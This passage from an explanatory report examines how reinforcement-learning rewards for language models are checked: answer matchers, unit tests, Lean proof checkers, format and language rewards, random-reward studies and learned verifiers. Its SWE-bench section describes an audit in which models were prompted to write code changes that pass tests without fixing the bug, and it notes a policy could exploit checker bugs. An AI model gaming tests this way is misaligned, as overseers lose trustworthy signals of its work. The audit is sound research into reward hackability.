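| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |

Xin says that the configurations received identical inputs, but the number of rewrites scored ranges from about 23,000 to about 31,000 because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. This may explain some of the spread in the results. The string normaliser's lead also disappears without the synthetic answers. But the gap between the two versions of Math-Verify remains large in both columns, and Xin found that they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Changing one setting can evidently affect the rewards a great deal, and Xin notes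 that researchers hardly ever report such settings.

The configuration that ends with SymPy never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but in 12.7% of cases it crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict. A training program still has to assign a reward in those cases, and if it assigns 0, the policy gets the same signal as from a rejection.

The same configuration also made predictable false-positive errors, because it allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000 between numbers. If the key is 10,000, it accepts 10,001. This tolerance is meant for rounding errors and makes no sense for a question that asks for a whole number. When Xin changed answers by one, the configuration rejected every altered answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards. Its average error rate of 16% combines these two groups. The other three configurations rejected every altered answer.

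Both studies tested Math-Verify, which had a recall of 0.93 on real mathematics responses but accepted a much smaller share of Xin's rewrites. These results are compatible because Xin deliberately varied the form of each answer, whereas a model tends to write answers in a few familiar ways. Xin also notes that the types of rewrite don't occur in equal proportions in real outputs. The audit is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at predicting how often they matter in training.

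The same caution applies to the cause of the errors. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of Math-Verify's failures when it read LaTeX, and Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy string handling, which would be easy to fix. But about half of the rewrites in that test were changes to whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets, so it was no better at handling sets. In the real responses that Xu and colleagues examined, the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Differences in wording are harder to fix than stray punctuation, because recognising that two phrases mean the same thing takes some understanding of language.

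### Where the judgment sits

Whoever worked out the key decides what an answer matcher counts as correct. If the key is wrong, the matcher rewards the wrong answer as consistently as it would reward the right one.

Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong keys in their review. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhu and Kang, who collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately false labels. Of these, 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed. The recall figures of Huang and colleagues leave out errors in the key, because they told GPT-4o to compare each response with the key and not to solve the problem itself.

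Programmers also make judgments when they write the equivalence rules. They decide whether 50% counts as 1/2, whether a missing unit is an error and how much rounding to allow. Xin decided which kinds of rewrite each checker should be able to handle, called this a judgement call, and published the list so that others could contest it.

The choice of questions probably matters most, because it determines how much the other two can go wrong. DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions included exam and competition problems, from regional contests to international olympiads, in fields such as algebra, calculus, probability and geometry. Their reference answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The people who set such exams normally have to work out the answers anyway to mark students, so much of the judgment behind R1-Zero's mathematics reward probably predates any attempt to train AI systems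 with it.

DeepSeek's multiple-choice science questions had four to eight options each. The checker only had to compare the chosen option with the key, which avoided most of the notation problems that brought recall below 0.6 in the science test by Huang and colleagues. But with so few options, a policy that guesses at random gets the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

Proofs have no such workaround. A correct proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and a hopeless one can both end with that statement, so an answer matcher that looked only at the last line would accept both. DeepSeek could therefore hardly have included proofs while it relied on matching answers, because checking a proof means checking its reasoning.

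Xu and colleagues object that developers often leave out questions whose answers are hard for rules to check, and that this limits what models learn. In their experiments, models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers were hard to check. The low false-positive rates of answer matchers were measured on questions that people had already selected for having a short, definite answer, so they may not hold for other questions.

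## Unit tests and proof checkers

Most programs can be written correctly in many ways, so a checker can't compare a submitted program with a stored one as it would compare two numbers. It can instead run the program and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A theorem can also have many correct proofs, so a proof checker checks each inference in the proof it receives. Both methods can judge solutions that nobody has written down in advance, but they make different mistakes from answer matchers.

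### What a unit test establishes

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Developers combine many tests into a suite, and a program normally counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers in ascending order, and a model writes a function that removes repeated values before sorting. The test suite runs the function on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4, 3, 2], [−1, 7, 0] and an empty list, and it passes every time. Given [2, 1, 2], the function would return [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2], but no list in the suite contains a repeated value, so the checker accepts a wrong program.

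Adding more tests helps only if they include the right inputs. If a generator draws five numbers at random between 1 and 1,000,000, only about one list in 100,000 will contain a repeat, so even a thousand such tests have roughly a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If it draws them between 1 and 10, about 70% of the lists will contain a repeat, and two or three tests will probably be enough. In either case, passing the suite is evidence that the program is correct, but not proof, because the suite contains only some of the infinitely many possible lists.

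The code that runs the tests can also be faulty. Ray wrote a deliberately careless checker for short Python functions, which used only the tests shown in the task and accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. It passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. As with Ray's arithmetic responses, these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would make such mistakes unprompted.

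### How DeepSeek built tests with a language model

The programming-contest problems in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data came with hidden tests of correctness and speed. *DeepSeek-R1* does not explain where those tests came from, but it describes how DeepSeek made tests for a different dataset, the "cold-start" responses used to fine-tune the base model before R1's reinforcement learning. R1-Zero skipped that stage, so the method below is not evidence about the tests used to train R1-Zero.

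For the cold-start data, DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Because the original tests were not public, DeepSeek prompted an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write small Python programs that generate inputs. DeepSeek requested varied and adversarial inputs, large enough to make bad programs exceed the time limit. The prompt's worked example, a problem about counting certain substrings of a word, included generators for random words, one letter repeated many times, and two alternating letters.

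DeepSeek then filtered the candidate tests in two phases. It ran correct submissions to find and remove invalid tests, and from the remainder it selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. Applied to the sorting task, the procedure would work roughly like this:

| Candidate input | Correct submissions | Submission that drops repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Valid, but does not expose this fault |
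| 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2 | Kept |
| Announces three numbers but supplies two | Crash or disagree | Not needed | Removed as invalid |

The generators produce only inputs, so the expected outputs presumably came from running the correct submissions.

The finished checker is still programmed, but a trained model helped write it. Calling the reward "rule-based" could easily mislead readers into thinking that people wrote all the rules.

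Somebody had already sorted the submissions into correct and incorrect, most likely the contest sites with their own private tests, so the judgment of what is correct did not come from DeepSeek-V2.5 either. In effect, DeepSeek built new tests from the results of tests it could not see. Because the method selects tests for the faults found in the collected submissions, it may miss mistakes that none of those submissions contained, and a policy that writes thousands of programs may well make some.

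### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, gave researchers an early measure of how much a small test suite can miss. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) extended its tests, using a language model to propose new inputs and a program to mutate them. The extended version adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), and it exposed many wrong programs that had passed the original tests. Gupta and Joshi report that scores on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

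A test suite with too few tests distorts pass@k more as k grows. If every program a model writes for a problem is wrong, but the suite accepts 5% of them, the model's pass@1 on that problem is 5% and its pass@20 is 64%.

Larger test suites also contain errors, so failing one doesn't prove that a program is wrong. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, Gupta and Joshi note that only about half of the apparent false positives (programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones) turned out to be wrong on inspection.

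### Correct programs that fail

Each HumanEval task gives the function's name and describes its inputs and outputs, so a test can call the function without relying on any other details of how it works. Tests from real software projects often rely on many more details.

In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model receives a report of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code to fix it. The checker then runs tests that failed before the project's developers fixed the problem, along with tests that check whether the change broke anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and released 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

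Even this set had many faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, which the description does not mention, so a correct fix that uses a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One such task came from a change that fixed three problems, and its tests covered all three although its description mentioned only one.

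The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where wrong rejections are most likely to appear. If all the other tasks were sound, the flawed share of the full set would be about 16%, or 82 tasks. OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the audit provides very little evidence about false positives.

Strict tests can also reward knowledge that the task was not meant to test. The tests for one Django task require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes while working on the task. A model that had not seen those notes could solve the problem as described and still fail the tests.

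OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, but later in 2026 it audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of those tasks, one by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, and one by five engineers per task. The first found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set) and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken, which could be low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

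This audit found that some tests were too strict and others covered too little of the requested feature, so that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. OpenAI attributes the strictness to the tests' original purpose, which was to validate one particular change to the developers' own code. Developers writing such tests have no reason to allow for every other way of making the change.

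### Deliberate and accidental false positives

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect changes that the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write changes meant to pass the tests of 49 tasks without fixing the problem. Rajan then compared the behaviour of each passing change with that of the developers' fix on further inputs, because some changes that were supposed to be wrong turned out to be the real fix. After Rajan removed those, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) had accepted a change that behaved differently from the developers' fix.

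With the same tests but a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs. The figure therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and a suite that seems safe against one policy may not be safe against a better one. A change that behaves differently from the fix is also not always wrong. In only 8.2% of tasks for the weaker model and 21.8% for the stronger one, the change differed from the fix on an input that the problem report describes.

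These models were trying to get wrong code accepted. Rajan also examined 873 changes from an open coding agent's training data that had passed their tests but differed in text from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9%) wrong, and estimates based on a second model's review range from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these judgments. If they are about right, roughly 93% of the accepted changes were correct. Huang and colleagues found a precision of at least 99% for answer matchers on mathematics, so the share of wrong solutions among those accepted was several times higher for these tests, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

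In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to improve weak suites failed on the reference fix, so they would have rejected a correct solution. Rajan also cites a study in which only 9.21% of model-written suites both accepted correct changes and rejected incorrect ones.

These results suggest that DeepSeek's filtering was essential. DeepSeek's model also had an easier job. Contest problems specify the format of inputs and outputs exactly, and DeepSeek-V2.5 only had to propose inputs, whereas Rajan's model had to write whole tests for large projects. Rajan also filtered, keeping only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong change failed, and obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong changes. Language models thus seem much better at proposing tests than at identifying which of their tests are correct.

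Gupta and Joshi conclude that unit tests, unlike answer matchers, mostly err by accepting incorrect code, but that tests written by a model mostly err by rejecting correct code. Their conclusion about unit tests in general fits HumanEval better than SWE-bench, where people wrote the tests and many of them reject correct code. Who wrote a test probably matters less than whether it checks only the behaviour that the task describes, and how much of that behaviour it covers.

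### What a proof checker establishes

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, so a proof checker does not have the sampling problem of unit tests. If Lean accepts a proof that a sorting function returns the right result for every list, that includes lists with repeated values, which unit tests might miss.

Lean is software and can have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in versions before 4.20.0 that let a proof appear to succeed although the kernel had not verified it in the ordinary way. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but a policy in training may find a similar bug before people do.

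There are good defences against this type of error. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends that in high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", users write the statement themselves in a trusted environment and pass it with the proposed proof to a tool called comparator. This tool builds the proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the requested statement, and can recheck it with a second, independently written checker. A bug in one checker then lets a false proof through only if the other has the same bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another independent checker, written in Lean itself, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Carneiro has also proved parts of the kernel correct.

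The manual lists assumptions that remain even with all these precautions, including that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, and that the person who wrote the trusted statement made no mistake.

### From the problem to the formal statement

As with the café problem, somebody has to translate the problem from words into Lean, and a small slip can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 is 0. On paper, (a − b) + b = a is true for any two whole numbers, but it is false for Lean's natural numbers because (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. Even a perfect prover would fail on it. The claim that a − b is never negative is false on paper, but true and very easy to prove in Lean.

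Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for faults of this kind in five sets of Lean problems. Their programs checked 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in total, and produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the programs certified the fault mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap heavily, many of the warnings may be false alarms, and just over half of the certified faults come from one dataset, which contained many unproved statements as axioms that a prover may cite without proof.

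The faults lower some scores and raise others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements by hand and tried two prover models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, which could not be proved, but after correction one model solved three and the other solved two. On another set, repairing statements that were weaker than intended lowered the scores, because the originals had been too easy. An AI system called Aristotle also solved a Lean version of an open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people noticed only afterward that the statement was weaker than what Erdős had meant.

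Checking a translation requires understanding both versions, and nobody has a set of rules for that. Language models can help but are far from reliable. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. They suggest using such models to select statements for people to review. Leaving the translation itself to a model can also reduce precision. In one system that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model translates answers into Lean before proving them, and the system's precision is 84.5%, well below that of simple answer matching on mathematics.

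For a problem already stated formally, a proof checker is probably the clearest example of a verifier, since it needs no answer key and, bugs aside, is sound in the complexity theorist's sense. For a problem stated in words, a person or a trained model still has to judge whether the formal statement matches it, just as someone has to use judgment when preparing an answer key or a test suite. But Lean reduces how much there is to judge. Once people have the statement right, they can rely on the kernel to check any number of proofs, most of them much longer than the statement.

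That one judgment can still be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose someone specifies that a sorting function's output must be in ascending order, and that a number must appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input. This specification does not require a number to appear as many times as it did in the input. The function that drops repeated values therefore meets the specification for every possible list, so a model could write a valid proof of this, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

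## Rewards for format and language

Programs can also check features of a response that are unrelated to whether the solution is correct. When DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, it rewarded a required layout and reasoning written in one language. Neither program is a verifier, even in the broad sense, because neither checks whether the solution is correct. Researchers have since trained other models with rewards that did not depend on correctness, and one of those models improved about three quarters as much as it did with an answer key. This result makes it less certain that R1-Zero's improvement came from the programs that did check solutions.

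### The format reward

R1-Zero's prompt required the model to put its reasoning inside "think" tags and its answer inside "answer" tags. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the format reward as an incentive to use the think tags, which make the reasoning easy to find and study. It is unclear whether the program also checked the answer tags. Either way, a response with correct tags and a wrong answer earned the full format reward.

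For some tasks, such as the *Tulu 3* prompts that set a minimum length, checking the form amounts to checking the solution. But the tags are irrelevant to whether a mathematics problem has been solved.

DeepSeek added the accuracy reward a and the format reward f with equal weight, so response i received rᵢ = aᵢ + fᵢ. Suppose every response in a group is well formatted, so that all of them receive the same f. Adding a constant raises the mean by f and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, which gives

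$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(a_i + f) - (\mathrm{mean}(a) + f)}{\mathrm{std}(a)} = \frac{a_i - \mathrm{mean}(a)}{\mathrm{std}(a)}$$

The format reward cancels, and the advantages are the same as if DeepSeek had rewarded accuracy alone.

The format reward has more influence before the policy has learned the layout. If each reward is 1 or 0 and the answer matcher can find an answer with or without the tags, a group might contain a correct response with tags, a correct one without, a wrong one with tags and a wrong one without. Their totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The correct response without tags gets the same advantage as the wrong one with them. If all four answers are wrong and only one response has tags, that response gets +1.73, so training makes a wrong solution more probable because of its layout.

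The format reward also affects training again whenever a response breaks the rule. If all 16 responses in one of DeepSeek's groups are wrong and one lacks the tags, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. The reward can therefore maintain the layout long after it has stopped affecting most groups.

### The language reward

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

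$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If 380 of 400 words are English and the target is English, the reward is 0.95, whether or not the reasoning makes sense.

Because this reward is a fraction, it cancels less often than the format reward. Suppose all four responses to a question are correct and well formatted, and their language rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. The standard deviation is tiny, so the advantages are still +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. GRPO would give the same advantages if the last response were wrong and the language rewards were equal. A few foreign words can thus determine the whole update on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

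DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned with the same cold-start data as R1. The reward kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model gradually mixed languages more during training. Performance with the reward was about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer reasoning that they can read.

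One comparison on a small model is weak evidence of how much the reward reduced R1's performance. But it shows that a programmed reward can work exactly as its designers intended without making the model more capable.

### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, cast doubt on inferences like crediting R1-Zero's gains to the accuracy reward once rewards for form are ruled out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on a fixed set of questions, and varied only the rule for assigning rewards. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

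| Reward | A response receives 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, on questions where this is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

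A coin toss accepts correct and wrong responses equally often (J = 0), so the policy should learn nothing from it. The incorrect labels should make the policy worse, since they reward only wrong answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these wrong answers follow from largely sound reasoning, which training then reinforces.

Shao and colleagues point out that when most of the responses rewarded at random are correct, most of the penalised ones are correct too. GRPO gives the two groups opposite advantages, so the correctness of the rewarded responses does not seem to explain why random rewards work.

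The format result most closely resembles DeepSeek's own format reward. Qwen2.5-Math's standard prompt already asks for the answer in a box, so the reward trains the model to follow this instruction. Some of the 13.8 points may come from answers that were already correct but that the test program had failed to find.

Random or incorrect rewards helped other models little. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed roughly flat with them and improved significantly only with true rewards. Meta's Llama models gained little or got worse. The effect also shrank on new problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and true rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the model's training data was collected, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

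### What Qwen could already do

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before they trained it. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code to solve the problem, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain from random rewards.

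Prompts can produce similar gains without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama models by more than 20 points. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on the same research, a prompt irrelevant to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, only two points less than the gain from random rewards.

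The starting score of 49.4% therefore probably understates what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to such weak baselines. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat ordinary prompting, such as showing the model a few worked examples, before anyone credits it with improving the model's reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template (the standard text wrapped around each question) substantially lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template.

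### Rival explanations

Shao and colleagues' main hypothesis is that random rewards brought out this behavior in Qwen through clipping, a rule that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 only to 0.012. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often on average, but clipping could turn these pushes into a slight preference for whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code. When they turned clipping off, they found no robust improvement, although single runs could still rise or fall by chance.

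Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result. In their repeated runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This comparison of sizes is not decisive, because large random contributions can cancel out over many steps while a small consistent bias adds up. Their training runs are better evidence, but runs with random rewards vary so much that a few of them can't settle the question.

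Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. For a group of G responses, of which n are correct, they calculate the expected loss of learning signal as n(G − n)/G, which is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect checker would give the correct responses a total signal of the same size, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models have steadier scores, but not why they improve.

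Chen and colleagues' experiments fit their proposal better. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. When the training questions were harder ones from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, but the fine-tuned Llama and a stronger 32-billion-parameter model did.

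Wu and colleagues instead blame contamination of Qwen's training data with test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was released after its training. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. True rewards steadily improved its score, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly lowered it.

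The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that memorised answers account for the gains. Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had learned more than the answers. Long arithmetic expressions are unlike competition problems, so random rewards may fail on them for reasons other than the lack of leaked answers. Chen and colleagues argue that their Llama result rules out contamination as the cause, but they also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and its teacher model.

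### The dispute in late 2026

In February 2026 Shao and colleagues revised their abstract. In the first version they had left the mechanism to future work, but they now attribute the gains to clipping bias and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". Gupta and Joshi still treat the question as open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B learned almost normally when the rewards for 40% of questions were inverted, but learned nothing at 50%. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

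In the newest account, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training and trained each one further with true or random rewards. Early versions barely improved with either, and later ones improved only with true rewards. Random rewards produced large gains only in versions from mid-training, the stage when developers add selected, high-quality data. The test problems were newly generated, so leaked answers can't fully explain these gains.

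In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two of these versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the first stage and the other from just after the start of mid-training. Across 16 runs with responses from the earlier version, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With responses from the later version, the later version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The difference between the two versions' gains must come from the models, since everything else was the same.

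The best runs gained far more than the averages. In the set with an average gain of 4.5 points, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for nearly all of the average gain, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each. Identifying the best run also requires an answer key, so choosing it uses some of the information that the rewards lacked.

Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one model's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. There were no training problems to learn from, so training probably made the model better at using skills it already had, or at presenting its answers in the expected form. *Same Answer, New Box (2026)* examines how much of the gain outside the training subject is due to answer format.

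### Which gains needed an answer key

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a developer could have obtained most of the gain without checking any answers. True rewards added another 7.7 points and may have worked differently. With them, the share of responses containing code rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something new. True rewards also kept their lead on AIME 2025, and they were the only rewards that significantly improved OLMo2 in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

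R1-Zero's results are harder to interpret because DeepSeek published no comparison run with random rewards. On AIME 2024, R1-Zero gained about 62 points, six times as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained with random rewards, although the base models and the length of training were very different. Clipping bias is also a less likely explanation for the gains of DeepSeek's models. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10, which allows a token's probability to become 11 times as large before clipping applies, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.2.

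Contamination is harder to rule out. AIME 2024 took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, including about six million in mathematics. It acknowledges that paraphrased questions could have survived. On China's 2024 national olympiad for secondary schools, which took place after the cutoff, R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Memorised answers can't explain that result, though R1 also had training besides programmed rewards.

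R1-Zero therefore probably needed correct verdicts for most of its gain, which is the part of the evidence that matters for the accusation against oversight research. Repeating the run with coin tosses in place of the accuracy reward would test this directly. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, recommends such runs as a standard control. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the original run at $202,000 in rented computing time, so a company or a well-funded laboratory could afford the test.

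## Learned verifiers and the cases in between

An answer matcher needs an answer key, so it cannot check solutions to a problem that nobody has solved yet. To get around this limit, researchers can train a model on the matcher's verdicts and use it to judge solutions to new problems. They have also built checkers that use the key in other ways or produce their own, and several of these are hard to classify as learned or programmed.

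### Training a model on an answer matcher's verdicts

Cobbe and colleagues built their verifier from about 7,500 school arithmetic problems with stored answers. They first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, to write solutions, and stopped after two passes through the data because further training made the solutions less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in all. They labelled each solution 1 if its final answer matched the stored one and 0 if it did not, then trained a second language model to predict the labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives essentially this procedure as the general way to train an outcome reward model.

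*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) writes the error that such training minimises, for a question q and a solution S, as

$$\ell = \big(f(q, S) - y\big)^2$$

where f is the model's score and y is the label. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions that begin with the same three lines go on to reach the right answer. If the model has to give a score after the third line, a score of 1 has an average error of 0.30, a score of 0.5 has 0.25, and a score of 0.7 has 0.21, which is the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the score towards the probability that a solution will end up matching the key.

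The finished model can give this probability for a problem that has no key. It extends the matcher's verdicts to new problems, provided that the features that distinguished correct solutions in the training data also distinguish them there. Cobbe and colleagues found signs that this ability is limited. With few training problems the verifier did not help, which they attributed to its memorising right answers instead of learning what sound reasoning has in common. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse clues. Results improved as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

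A stronger generator can also make wrong solutions harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong solutions at first, but only 17% when the solutions came from a stronger model.

The labels have a weakness of their own, because a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) report in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that, in the best earlier results on the same arithmetic problems, 14.0% of the solutions with a right final answer contained a reasoning error.

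Still, a learned verifier does not have to repeat every mistake in its labels. The verifier in Cobbe's paper gave a low score to one solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. An answer matcher would have accepted that solution. The researchers picked this example and four others by hand, so it shows only that this can happen.

### Labels for individual steps

Suppose a model solves the café problem by writing that each crate of 18 oranges makes 5 glasses of juice, that 14 crates therefore make 84 glasses, and that 84 glasses at $4 bring in $336. The first two steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. The outcome label is therefore 1, while a person labelling the steps would write 0, 0 and 1.

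In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels of this kind. They chose which solutions to send to the annotators so that each label would be more useful. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compares this model with an outcome reward model by having each pick the best of many solutions to competition problems. The process reward model picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. OpenAI also claimed an advantage for alignment. The mathematics of training is nearly the same for both kinds of model. The *OVM* paper uses the same squared error for each, with one label per solution for the outcome model and one per step for the process model.

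Lightman's labels came from people judging the reasoning, whereas Cobbe's came from comparing final answers. Both projects predate R1, and later researchers have looked for step labels that cost less than expert annotation. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method that samples continuations from a step and estimates the step's quality from how many of them reach the right answer. If 7 of 8 continuations from one step reach the right answer, but only 1 of 8 from the next, the second step probably contains a mistake.

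The labels therefore still come from the answer matcher, even though the trained model judges steps. The estimate also measures something slightly different from validity. A policy may correct an error later, so that a bad step gets a good score, or it may fail to finish a sound but unfamiliar argument.

*LeanPRM* uses step labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. Lean supplies the training labels for this verifier, as the answer matcher did for Cobbe's. The approach could help with the informal proofs that DeepSeek left out, although the labels can be no better than the match between the written steps and their formal versions.

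### A model that compares answers with the key

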